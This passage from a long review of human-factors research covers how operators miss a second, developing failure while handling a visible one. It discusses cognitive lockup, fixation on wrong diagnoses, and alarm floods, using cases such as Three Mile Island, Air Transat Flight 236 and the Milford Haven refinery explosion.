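Schreuder and Mioch admit that this condition gave participants an incentive to finish first, but note that people did so just as often in the relaxed condition, which had no such incentive. There, participants had 55 seconds, enough to switch, put out the urgent fire and return in time to save the normal one, for 3 + 1 = 4 points. Finishing first could match that only if they were certain of saving both fires. The scoring therefore does not explain why so many people in the relaxed condition finished a nearly completed job first.

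Their answer defends the finding on time pressure less convincingly. The incentive should have increased lockup in the hurried condition. But if time pressure itself made people more willing to switch, the two effects could have canceled out, and the data would look the same.

### A price on switching

Before this experiment, Mioch and colleagues had put lockup into a computer model of a pilot, meant to help designers find cockpit layouts that invite errors. Each of the pilot's goals has a priority, which rises while the goal waits. The pilot switches only if the new goal's priority is higher than the current one's plus a switching cost:

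switching cost = starting cost × (time pressure + number of active goals)

Time pressure is the time a task needs divided by the time available, and a ratio below 0.75 counts as zero. The number of active goals includes the current one.

Singh describes a scenario from the same research project. A pilot is watching a thunderstorm near the destination when an engine fails. The pilot recognizes the failure but keeps watching the storm for a while before dealing with the engine. Suppose, for illustration, watching the storm has a priority of 5, the engine failure has a priority of 6.3, and the starting cost is 0.5.

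| Situation | Switching cost | Priority needed to switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, no time pressure | 0.5 × (0 + 2) = 1.0 | above 6.0 | switches to the engine |
| Two goals, time pressure 0.9 | 0.5 × (0.9 + 2) = 1.45 | above 6.45 | keeps watching the storm |
| Three goals, no time pressure | 0.5 × (0 + 3) = 1.5 | above 6.5 | keeps watching the storm |

If the engine's priority rises by 0.1 per second, the pilot under time pressure switches after about a second and a half. In the model, this delay counts as lockup. This account differs from attentional tunneling because the pilot knows in all three rows that the engine matters more.

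The fire experiment does not support the model's treatment of time pressure, although Mioch worked on both. The formula also leaves out how close a job is to being finished, the one factor that had a clear effect in the experiment. A modeler could account for this by raising the current goal's priority as the job nears its end, but would need data to decide by how much.

Other evidence on workload is mixed. Looije and Mioch (2011), in *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, measured how long 16 pilots in a realistic flight simulator took to start on a new, high-priority task. The results suggested that time pressure and a larger number of tasks make lockup more likely, as the model predicts. They caution that lockup is rarely observable, which limits what experiments can establish. By contrast, a 2006 study by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman found that people handling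 emergencies on a ship became overloaded but switched between tasks more often than the best strategy required.

The conflict may come from the kind of pressure involved. Schreuder and Mioch used a fixed deadline and warn that deadlines that change as a situation develops might affect people differently. The difference between pilots in a simulator and students with 15 minutes of training may also matter. The disagreement is easy to miss in some later accounts. Singh's review correctly states in one place that time pressure did not greatly increase lockup in the fire experiment, but states in another that it did.

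### Choosing among tasks under overload

Christopher Wickens, whose SEEV model predicts where people look, has also modelled how they choose between tasks. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) presents the strategic task overload management (STOM) model, which applies when people have several tasks and can do only one at a time. At each step, the simulated operator either stays with the current task or switches to one that is waiting.

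A waiting task is more attractive when it is important, interesting, easy and salient, meaning that the reminder to do it is noticeable. Salience does not apply to the current task, which needs no reminder. Because STOM splits SEEV's value term into priority and interest, it can predict that an operator will choose a fascinating repair over a duller job they know is more important.

Wickens and colleagues pooled results from 31 experiments to quantify the model. People stayed with their current task about 60% of the time, plus or minus about two percentage points. They chose an easy task over a hard one 63% of the time. Priority seemed to have little effect. In a 1994 flight simulation, it affected how long pilots stayed on a task, but it did not clearly affect whether they started it. In later experiments with four competing tasks, people favored an easy, salient task over one they rated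 as more interesting and more important.

A developing failure may be important, but it is often quiet and hard to understand. If people choose tasks as STOM predicts, they may know that the failure matters and still work on an easier problem that has a flashing light.

The general reluctance to switch is too weak to explain a long episode of lockup. The model simulates a decision roughly every 0.7 seconds. If the operator stayed with a probability of 60% each time, the chance of staying through ten decisions, or about seven seconds, would be less than 1% (0.6 to the tenth power). Something about the tasks themselves must make staying much more likely. The 60% estimate also comes mostly from laboratory tasks in which participants had to divide their turns equally between two activities and switch at random, and in which staying too long had no consequences.

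The difficulty of a task may help keep people on it. Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2016), in *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, describe a version of the model in which people avoid hard tasks but are less likely to leave one once they have started. This could apply to fault-finding, which is often hard. But Meij found that a harder diagnosis did not increase lockup, so the two lines of research conflict on what holds people to a task. In a later review, *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)*, Wickens and Gutzwiller (2017) say that accumulating research supports the model as a predictive method but has also exposed uncertainties.

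People may also postpone the second failure because they have almost finished dealing with the first. The 2015 paper raises this possibility but leaves it open for lack of data. The fire experiments had already found such an effect, but the stakes were small and the participants inexperienced.

### When finishing first makes sense

People often have good reason to finish what they are doing. Someone who leaves a job halfway has to work out later where they were and what has changed. A job can also be worth finishing just because it is short.

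Suppose the first fault needs five more seconds of work and does one unit of damage for every second it waits. The second needs 60 seconds of work and does three units for every second it waits. If the operator finishes the first repair before switching, the second fault waits five seconds and does 15 units of damage. If the operator switches immediately, the first fault waits 60 seconds and does 60 units. Finishing the first repair is much better, even though the second fault does damage three times as fast.

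A deadline can change which fault should be fixed first. Suppose the second fault becomes irreversible after 62 seconds. An operator who finishes the first job before starting the second will fix the second fault at 65 seconds, which is too late. Clearing short jobs first therefore works well when damage builds up steadily, but badly when there is a point of no return, as there is for an aircraft losing height.

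Schreuder and Mioch counted every case of finishing the current task before turning to the urgent fire as lockup, but their participants did not know the urgent fire's deadline. Some of them may have made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. Kerstholt's participants are harder to defend, because stabilizing the second subsystem would have given them more time whatever the deadline was.

Airline pilots on a landing approach have a clear deadline. Singh explains that the aircraft's speed, position and rate of descent should be stable by about 1,000 feet above the ground. If they are not, the crew should climb away and try again. Pilots often continue anyway, and many fatal accidents during approach and landing have followed. Landing is the last step of a long job, so this looks like a real-world case of the completion effect.

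Singh claims that pilots become more likely to persist once a task is at least 90% done. The studies behind that figure were about whether people would complete unfinished projects, so applying it to pilots is an extrapolation. The accident record also does not show whether pilots knew that their approach was unstable or saw the readings and judged them good enough.

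## Third account: a wrong diagnosis absorbs the new evidence

On the third account, attention capture happens when people decide early what is wrong, then take signs of the developing failure for more of the same fault or blame the instrument. They judge the signs harmless, rather than missing them or putting off dealing with them. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods, who study how people manage complex systems, set out this view in 1990. They call the error *fixation*, which means failing to revise a diagnosis when new evidence counts against it.

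The first diagnosis is usually sensible, given what people know at the time. It becomes a fixation only if they hold on to it despite clues that could have changed their minds. Someone who never learned what a clue means is ignorant rather than fixated, though the two are hard to tell apart in practice. A fixated person thinks there is only one problem, whereas a person in "cognitive lockup" knows there is a second one still to deal with, although some writers use the two terms interchangeably.

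### Three patterns of fixation

One of the three patterns De Keyser and Woods describe is "this and nothing else", in which people stick to one explanation and may repeat the same action or recheck the same data without getting anywhere. Two teams showed this pattern in *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid*, a simulator study of a heart attack during a caesarean section. They committed themselves to a diagnosis of amniotic fluid embolism, in which fluid from around the baby enters the mother's blood, and never diagnosed the heart attack, although the researchers had tried to make its signs as clear as possible.

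In "everything but that", people consider many explanations but never the right one. In 1992, Cook and colleagues described such a case from heart surgery. An infusion device was supposed to give the patient a controlled drip of a drug that lowers blood pressure. The team started the device with a tap in the line closed, so it detected no flow and sounded an alarm. When someone opened the tap, the drug poured in. The device detected flow by counting drops, and a continuous stream has no drops, so it sounded the same alarm again.

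The patient's blood pressure fell, so the team switched the device off, which cut its power but did not stop the drug. The pressure fell further, and the doctors looked for a cause elsewhere because they assumed a device that was off could not be delivering anything. They found the nearly empty bag only when they went to hang another drug beside it. By then they were already treating the low pressure correctly, which they could do without knowing its cause, and the patient came to no harm.

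In the third pattern, "everything is OK", people explain away each sign of trouble. The air traffic controller handling Flight 401 did something like this when he attributed the reading of 900 feet to a radar error.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. Pressure rose in the loop of water that cooled the core, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed moments later, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

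The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

They also had no direct measure of how much water surrounded the core. They judged it by the level in the *pressurizer*, a tank of water and steam that keeps the loop under pressure. A high level normally means the loop is full. But the relief valve was at the top of this tank, and as the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the loop started to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the loop as a whole was losing water.

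At first the water level in the pressurizer had fallen, and 13 seconds into the accident the operators had turned on a pump. After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and added roughly 1,000 gallons a minute. When the level climbed, it was natural to conclude that too much water was going in. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operators shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

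The high level was the visible fault, and the leak that caused it was the developing failure. The operators' correction therefore removed water that the core needed.

Other readings pointed to the leak. Pressure kept falling, which made little sense if the loop was overfull. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hotter than 200°F, which the emergency procedures gave as a sign that the valve was open. The operators knew about the temperature but later testified that they did not think it meant anything new, because a valve had been leaking slightly and the pipe usually ran hot.

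Their instructions and training were little help. According to the President's Commission, the procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping unless someone closed a backup valve called the block valve. The US nuclear regulator had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system and given too little attention to leaks of this size.

The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, more than two hours after the leak began. By then, the core had begun to overheat, and about half of it eventually melted. Many accounts credit a supervisor who had recently arrived for the next shift with seeing what the tired crew could not. One of the operators, Edward Frederick, testified that an incoming supervisor suggested closing the valve. But he also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try, which weakens the episode as evidence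 for the value of a fresh observer.

### Air Transat Flight 236

Air Transat Flight 236 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic on 24 August 2001 after its pilots treated a fuel leak as an imbalance between the tanks. They glided to a landing in the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the report of Portugal's air accident investigators, draws on interviews with the crew as well as flight data. Much of what we know about the pilots' reasoning comes from their later accounts, because someone accidentally erased 90 minutes of the cockpit voice recording after landing.

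The Airbus A330 left Toronto for Lisbon with 46.9 metric tons of fuel, 5.5 tons more than regulations required. Mechanics had replaced its right engine a few days earlier and fitted mismatched fuel and hydraulic pipes. The pipes rubbed against each other, and at 04:38 the fuel pipe cracked.

Twenty minutes later, the crew made a routine check. The fuel was within 0.2 tons of the expected amount, but the right engine had less oil than the left. The oil in the right engine was much colder, at 65°C compared with 110°C, and the oil pressure was almost twice as high. The fuel leak had caused all three differences. Fuel passes through a heat exchanger on its way to the engine and cools the oil there, and the leak had made far more fuel than usual flow through it. Cold oil is thicker, so it needs more pressure to move and returns to its tank more slowly.

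None of this was in the manuals, and the readings were all within limits. The pilots suspected faulty indications and called the airline's maintenance center at 05:21. While they worked on the oil problem, the aircraft automatically moved 3.2 tons of fuel from a tank in the tail to the right wing. This partly replaced the leaking fuel and delayed the imbalance warning. GPIAA gives the delay as 15 minutes in its findings and about 25 elsewhere in its report.

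| Time | What happened | Fuel left (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 04:38 | Leak starts | 23.7 |
| 05:11 | Main transfer from the tail tank begins | 18.7 |
| 05:33 | Imbalance message appears | 12.3 |
| 05:36 | Crew feed the right engine from the left wing | 11.4 |
| 05:45 | Crew divert to the Azores | 8.7 |
| 05:54 | Crew feed the left engine from the right wing | 5.9 |
| 06:13 | Right engine stops | 0.7 |
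| 06:26 | Left engine stops | 0 |

The message at 05:33 was a white advisory, the mildest kind of alert the aircraft gave. It meant one wing held 3 tons more fuel than the other. The screen did not show a procedure, so the crew should have looked one up in a handbook, but the captain worked from memory. He opened the *crossfeed valve*, which connects the two sides of the fuel system, and turned off the pumps in the right wing. Fuel from the left wing was now feeding both engines and escaping through the leak. The handbook included a caution that crews should use a different procedure if they suspected a leak.

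Shortly afterward, the pilots saw that they had at least 7 tons less fuel than planned. They checked their paperwork and the engine readings and found nothing to explain it. The cabin crew looked out at the wings and engines for signs of a leak, but it was dark and they saw none. With no specific warning of a leak, both pilots came to believe that a computer was giving them false figures.

By about 05:50, they thought the right wing tank might be leaking, since the right engine was running normally. The captain rejected the leak procedure because he believed it would require a descent to 20,000 feet and so shorten their range. At 05:54 he switched the left engine to fuel from the right wing, to use that fuel before it leaked away. This made sense if the tank was leaking, and it also protected the fuel in the left wing for a time. When the maintenance center asked whether the left engine could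 be leaking, he briefly switched back.

The pilots considered two explanations and took some precautions in case the one they thought less likely was correct. But they told investigators that they still suspected a computer error after the right engine had stopped.

### Why the diagnosis seemed reasonable

GPIAA concluded that the crew were very unlikely to notice the fuel loss before the imbalance message. The first account fits that period better, since the pilots did not remember seeing the messages about the tail tank. The third account applies to the 40 minutes between the imbalance message and the first engine failure, when the pilots were looking at fuel figures and did not believe them.

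The captain's quick response to the message is also understandable. When pilots practiced engine failures in simulators, they monitored fuel balance as a routine task. Neither pilot had trained for a fuel leak or experienced one, and few airlines, if any, taught pilots about them. The airline had taught them to trust the monitoring system to warn them of anything serious, but the system could not detect a leak. At Three Mile Island, too, the operators were following a rule that normally protected the plant.

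Treating the visible fault made both accidents worse. GPIAA calculated that if the Air Transat crew had ignored the imbalance and left the crossfeed valve closed, they would have landed with about 3.9 tons of fuel in the left wing. If at 05:45 they had followed the procedure for an engine leak, they would have had about 5.1 tons.

### Evidence that would have separated the diagnoses

A reading helps distinguish two diagnoses only if it is more likely under one than the other. A leak on one side would cause a fuel imbalance, but so could engines burning fuel at different rates. To tell these apart, the crew could have added the fuel still on board to the fuel the engines had used. The total should equal the fuel at departure unless some has been lost.

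By 05:33, 12.2 tons remained and 6.65 had leaked, on GPIAA's figures, so the engines must have used about 28. The sum would have been

12.2 + 28 = 40.2 tons, compared with 46.9 at departure

The fuel page on the pilots' screen showed the fuel remaining and the fuel used. Standard procedures required the pilots to check these figures at each waypoint, but little fuel had leaked by the last check.

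This calculation rules out uneven burning, but a faulty fuel gauge could also produce the missing 6.7 tons. The readings after the crew opened the crossfeed valve were a better test for a faulty gauge. Each engine normally burned about 2.6 tons an hour, so the left wing should have lost 5.2 tons an hour when it supplied both, but it lost about 18.9. In six minutes, it would lose 1.9 tons instead of 0.5. A computer error would be unlikely to change the left wing's rate of loss just when the crew connected it to the right engine. But the screen showed quantities, not rates, so a busy crew would have had to write down two readings and calculate the rate.

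In June 1997, the pilots of a Virgin A340 flying from London to Tokyo had correctly diagnosed a leak in similar circumstances. They noticed a large difference in fuel between the wings, watched it for 15 minutes, and compared the remaining fuel with what the engines had used. They turned back and landed safely after losing 20 tons of fuel. Two months later, an Air France crew responded to an imbalance on an A320 by opening the crossfeed valve, as the Air Transat crew did. They considered a leak as one of four possible causes but could not confirm it. They closed the valve once the tanks were balanced, and landed with one engine stopped and about 900 kilograms of fuel left.

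At Three Mile Island, the operators could have directly tested whether the relief valve was open by closing the block valve, a second valve on the same line. This would have changed very little if the relief valve was already shut, but if it was open, the leak would have stopped and the operators could have watched the pressure respond.

It can be right to keep a diagnosis after seeing evidence against it. Suppose a pilot thinks a false reading is 50 times as likely as a serious leak, then sees a clue that is ten times as likely with a leak as with a false reading. The odds are still 5 to 1 in favor of a false reading. A second, independent clue of the same strength makes the leak twice as likely as the false reading. But if the pilot has dismissed the first clue and judges the second alone, the odds come out at 5 to 1 again, and the same can happen with every later clue.

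Something like this may have happened on Flight 236. The pilots had already attributed the odd oil readings to faulty indications when the fuel figures looked wrong. Together, the oil and fuel readings pointed to the right engine. GPIAA explains that people tend to adjust their picture of a situation to the latest information without rechecking the evidence that formed it. But someone who changed the diagnosis at every odd reading would never form a coherent picture, because many warnings are false.

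### What medical simulations add

Accident reports can show that people explained evidence away, but not how much an early diagnosis contributed to the error. Experimenters can measure this by giving some people a wrong diagnosis and others a correct one, then showing both groups the same case.

*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* used this approach in a randomized simulator trial with medical participants. The paper concluded that a diagnosis supplied in advance can easily lead to fixation. Among participants given a wrong diagnosis, those who corrected it and those who did not had similar experience, knowledge and personalities, and asked about the patient's history to a similar extent. The difference seemed to be whether they asked a few specific questions. This fits the two accidents, where the crews gathered plenty of information but did not make the comparison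 that would have exposed the error.

*The impact of the framing effect on performance*, a randomized study of a simulated anaesthetic emergency, found no such effect. Doctors received a handover with either a misleading or a neutral emphasis before the simulation began, and the two groups took about equally long to reach the correct diagnosis. A slanted handover probably influences people less than an explicit wrong diagnosis, and people may also give less weight to someone else's suggestion than to their own conclusions. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any misleading start will fix people on a wrong diagnosis.

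*Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, found that doctors who anchored on an early feature of a case took longer to reach the correct diagnosis. This is weaker evidence, because holding on to a wrong idea delays the correct diagnosis almost by definition. None of the three studies gave people one fault to work on while a separate, more serious one developed, so they are evidence about diagnosis and only indirect evidence about attention capture.

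### When the two problems are unrelated

The third account works best when the visible fault and the developing failure share symptoms. The high pressurizer level at Three Mile Island and the fuel imbalance on Flight 236 were both signs of leaks. The account fits Flight 401 less well, because the crew correctly suspected that the nose gear lamp itself had failed, and no diagnosis of the dark lamp could have explained the falling altimeter reading.

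A different belief, that they were flying level, may have misled the pilots if the NTSB was right that they probably cut the power in response to rising airspeed. In level flight, rising airspeed suggests too much power, but it can also mean that the aircraft is descending. The pilots would then have taken a sign of the descent as a sign of too much power. That would be a small fixation error, but it concerned the autopilot and does not explain why the lamp held their attention.

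When people suspect their instruments, fixation can extend to unrelated problems, because a faulty gauge or computer could explain almost any reading. The controller of Flight 401 could dismiss the altitude on his display without any theory about the landing gear. Such suspicion is often justified, since instruments fail and systems give false alarms. Whether people believe a true warning therefore depends partly on how many false ones they have already seen.

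## Fourth account: alarm design causes the error, and hindsight exaggerates it

People who supervise a complex system learn from experience how seriously to take its alarms. If most alarms have needed no response, it is reasonable to take the next one lightly. Supporters of the fourth account of attention capture therefore examine the alarm system before the operator. They argue that bad alarm design can hide a developing failure from a competent and attentive crew. Many of them add that investigators, who know how the accident ended, overestimate how easy the failure was to find.

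### The alarm problem

David Woods, who described fixation with De Keyser in 1990, set out what he called the "alarm problem" in 1995. An alarm should direct a person's attention to something that needs it. Similarly, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be useful and relevant, and that the operator should have a defined response to it. Woods argued that alarms are worst at directing attention when people most need them.

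A single alarm on a quiet day is fairly easy to interpret. When a fault spreads, one cause sets off many alarms, and the operator has to work out which are consequences of the others. The operator also has to keep the process stable while looking for the cause, whereas a mechanic can take a broken pump out of service to examine it.

Even one alarm can be ambiguous. In *Alarm initiated activities*, the ergonomist Neville Stanton gives the example of an operator who is filling a tank from a storage vessel when an alarm indicates that the pump has overheated. The pump may be faulty, the vessel may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have left a valve closed. The alarm does not show which, and the operator can only check the causes that come to mind. If the same fault also set off alarms for low flow and a low tank level, the operator would have three alarms for one problem.

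The importance of an alarm also depends on what else is happening. Low flow through a pump matters if the pump should be running, but it is normal after a shutdown, so a fixed priority for that alarm will be wrong in one of those cases. The infusion device in the heart surgery case had a worse version of this fault, since it sounded the same alarm whether no drug was flowing or the drug was pouring in.

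An operator who is busy with one fault has to decide whether a new alarm justifies an interruption. But to find out what the alarm means, the operator usually has to stop and look at it, which is already an interruption. Woods thought that a good alarm system would give people enough information to make this judgment at a glance. Stanton similarly proposes that the system should just show that a problem is waiting unless it needs immediate action, because an alarm that attracts attention also distracts the operator from other work.

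One alarm can also block another. On the Apollo 13 moon mission in 1970, low pressure in a hydrogen tank set off a warning shortly before an oxygen tank failed. The two gases shared a warning circuit, and NASA's review board found that the hydrogen warning kept the circuit from sounding again when the oxygen pressure rose too high. Even a vigilant crew would have had no second alarm to hear. That alarm might not have saved the oxygen tank, which failed less than two minutes after its pressure began to climb.

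### The explosion at Milford Haven

The standard example of an alarm flood is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. That morning, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. Staff shut down all the units it supplied except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

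HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* attributes the explosion to failures in management, equipment and control systems during the upset, not directly to the storm. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel in the cracking unit whose outlet valve had stuck shut, though the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system to the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas. A drum before the flare was meant to catch liquid, but it could not handle this much, and its outlet pipe broke.

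About 20 metric tons of liquid and vapor escaped. It reached a source of ignition about 110 meters away and exploded at 13:23, about five hours after the trouble began. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and nobody died. The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn. They lasted until Tuesday evening.

The staff had faced a barrage of alarms throughout those five hours. According to HSE's full 1997 investigation report, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds on average.

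The staff were trying to keep the disturbed cracking unit running, which was the visible fault, while liquid built up in a vessel inside it and a second failure developed. The control room displays gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

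That conclusion is weaker than a claim that the alarms caused the explosion. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false valve indication, which resembled the one at Three Mile Island. The alarm count shows that two people could not have read and thought about every alarm, but not what they would have done with a shorter list.

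### How many alarms a person can handle

Two documents have shaped industrial practice on alarm rates. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of companies that run industrial plants. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation, whose 2016 edition gives targets for the number of alarms per operator. The table compares those targets with the alarm rate at Milford Haven and with a range for nuclear power stations that Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites from a 1992 paper by Hickling.

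| | Alarms in 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| Average that is very likely to be acceptable (ISA-18.2) | about 1 |
| Highest average an operator can manage (ISA-18.2) | about 2 |
| Start of an alarm flood (ISA-18.2) | more than 10 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | about 250, for two operators |
| Nuclear power station, major incident | 500 to 3,000 |

Under the standard, a flood ends when the rate falls below five alarms in ten minutes, and a plant should be in flood less than about 1% of the time. EEMUA's guide has a separate benchmark for the first ten minutes after a major upset. Up to ten alarms in that period should be manageable, but more than 100 will probably make the operator stop using the alarm system.

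These limits are reasonable given how much work an alarm requires. Stanton divides the work into observing the alarm, accepting it, analyzing it, investigating the cause if necessary, correcting the problem and monitoring the result. Control room engineers told researchers that they quickly judge whether to ignore an alarm, keep an eye on it, deal with it superficially or investigate. Even when they suspect an alarm needs investigating, they may first try to clear it and see what happens. When alarms arrive every 2.4 seconds, operators hardly have time even for the initial judgment.

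The limits are still rules of thumb. Ten alarms with an obvious common cause may be easier to handle than two that contradict each other. Averages can also mislead. A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so a plant with 100 alarms in one ten-minute period during a fault and 40 during the rest of the day would average just under one per period. It would meet the target for normal running, yet the 100 alarms would still overwhelm its operator.

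Reducing the number of alarms also has risks, because someone has to decide in advance which ones people can do without, and nobody can fully foresee the circumstances in which an alarm will be needed. Eastern Air Lines disabled the amber altitude light at low altitude, which probably seemed a sensible way to remove a nuisance, but it meant the light did not warn the crew when Flight 401 started to descend.

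### The chance that an alarm is true

Most of the alarms in a flood may be accurate, but they are a problem because there are so many and they repeat the same information. False alarms cause trouble even when they come one at a time, because they change what people expect the next alarm to mean.

Three quantities determine the probability that an alarm is true. The *hit rate*, h, is the share of real failures that set off the alarm. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of normal checks that set it off. The *base rate*, b, is the share of all checks on which there is a real failure. True alarms then make up hb of all checks, and false alarms make up f(1 − b). The probability that an alarm is true is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

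P = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a system makes 100,000 checks, and 100 of them involve a real failure. The alarm goes off for 99% of the failures and 5% of the normal checks. The operator therefore gets 99 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about 1.9% of the 5,094 alarms are true.

The operator needs to know the chance of a failure when there is an alarm. Many people expect this to be close to 99%, but that figure is the chance of an alarm when there is a failure. Because failures are rare, normal checks produce far more alarms in total than failures do.

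| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Base rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 99% | 5% | 1 in 20 | 51% |

A perfect hit rate barely helps, while cutting false alarms helps much more. With the same sensor, though, a designer can usually cut them only by making the alarm less sensitive, so the alarm in the third row misses ten failures in every 100 instead of one. Designers of safety systems tend to prefer the extra false alarms, because a missed failure may be a disaster and a false alarm wastes only a little time.

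The last row illustrates Woods's point about context. If failures are 50 times as common during a storm, the same alarm is far more likely to be correct then than on a calm day. An operator who learned to distrust it on calm days may still distrust it during the storm.

Whether to respond to an alarm that is true 1.9% of the time depends on how long each check takes and how much damage a missed failure could do. If each check takes two minutes, the operator will spend about 103 minutes checking alarms for every real failure found. That is well worth it if the failure could destroy the plant. But someone who ignores every alarm will be right 98% of the time, and may go weeks without seeing any sign that this is a bad policy.

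Experiments show that people adjust to false alarms. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and most participants responded to about the same percentage of alarms as were true, a pattern known as probability matching. In other studies, people with unreliable alarms responded more slowly, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

The effect may be weaker in real work. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues studied nearly 500 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Almost half were false, but controllers at centers with more false alerts were not slower to respond or more likely to ignore a true one. They were watching the traffic anyway and had often acted before the alert came. Operators who learn about problems only from alarms don't have this protection against missing a true one.

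### What investigators know that operators did not

An investigator at Milford Haven could start with the broken pipe and trace the liquid back to a closed valve, while the operators had to work forward from the alarms without knowing that there would be an explosion. Knowing the outcome makes the important signals stand out and the rest seem irrelevant.

Knowing the outcome can distort judgments about how well people did their jobs. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to review anesthesia cases in which a patient had been injured. They made two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

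*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) argues that blaming an accident on someone's error is "fundamentally a social and psychological process" and not an objective, technical one. It points out that both good and poor decisions can turn out well or badly, so the outcome is weak evidence of a decision's quality. An investigation, in the book's view, should start with the error and go on to ask why the action made sense at the time.

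They also warn researchers about their own position. Someone who blames a disaster on the organization is claiming a say in how hundreds of people do their jobs, and the causes a researcher names may figure in legal disputes over who pays for the damage. This concern applies as much to the fourth account as to the others, because an investigator who wants better alarms can single out a confusing display in hindsight as easily as another investigator can single out an inattentive operator.

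The hindsight objection is stronger for some accidents than for others. Pilots must monitor altitude on every flight, so we can say that someone on Flight 401 should have been watching it without relying on knowledge of the crash. It is much harder to say that the crew of Flight 236 should have recognized a fuel leak from their oil readings, since no manual made the connection. A fair test is whether someone with the same information and training, but no knowledge of the outcome, would have picked out the same signal.

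### Do the labels explain anything?

In 2004, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel took the criticism further, arguing that some popular concepts in the field are *folk models*, which sound like scientific explanations but add nothing to what everyone already knows. Their main example was automation complacency, but they made the same complaint about "loss of situation awareness". *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

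Their first objection was that these concepts replace one label with another without breaking the behavior down into measurable parts. Suppose an investigator says that a crew missed a descent because they had lost situation awareness. If the only evidence for the loss is the missed descent, the explanation is circular. They also objected that no observation could disprove such a claim, and that people apply the concepts to situations far from those researchers developed them in.

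Fixation and cognitive lockup are open to the same criticism. Stanton notes that Moray and Rotenberg could not tell whether lockup was the cause or the result of people handling faults one at a time. If the two cannot be separated, the term "lockup" names the behavior without explaining it.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. Researchers can measure all three through people's behavior, their physiological responses and their own ratings. In a simulator, for example, an experimenter can pause the flight, blank the displays and ask the pilot for the current altitude.

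They also argued that these concepts are distinct from performance. A pilot whose autopilot is working may keep perfectly to the planned altitude without knowing what it is. The flight looks fine until the autopilot fails, but measuring the pilot's situation awareness could reveal the problem beforehand. They said the concepts are useful in practice because a person who is overloaded needs different help from one who has lost track of the situation.

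This answers the charge of circularity where researchers take such measurements. It also largely answers the charge that the concepts cannot be proved wrong, since Iani and Wickens's prediction about tunneling failed, as did the capacity explanation of lockup that Meij tested.

The reply covered complacency less fully. Complacency had been Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, but it was not one of the three concepts the reply was written to defend. Like tunneling, it can only be judged against a standard for how often a person should check. Even someone who checks a system at the best possible rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails, so missing a failure does not prove complacency.

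The experiments also do little to justify using these labels after an accident. On Flight 401, for example, nobody asked the crew during the flight what altitude they thought they were at. In a control room, an operator usually accepts an alarm by pressing a button, and the system may record the time. That record shows that someone pressed the button, but not whether they read the alarm, misunderstood it or only wanted to stop the noise.

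## How often second failures are missed, and whether they are seen

The four accounts of attention capture differ on what happens before anyone acts on the developing failure. People may not see it, may see it but put it off, or may mistake it for something else. The account based on alarm design allows for all three, since bad alarms can hide a signal, delay a response or make a true warning look false. An onlooker could not tell the three apart, because in each case nobody acts at first, but they should differ in where people look, when they act and what they remember.

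### What each account predicts

| | Where people look | When they act | What they remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't perceive the failure | At the visible fault, or at the signal without registering it | Soon after something draws their attention to it | Nothing before that moment |
| They notice it but postpone it | At the signal, early on | When the first job is done | Noticing it and deciding to wait |
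| They misread it | At the signal, perhaps repeatedly | When new evidence or another person changes the diagnosis | The reading, and how they explained it |
| Alarms hide it | Around the alarm display | Later, the more alarms there are | Many alarms, but perhaps not this one |

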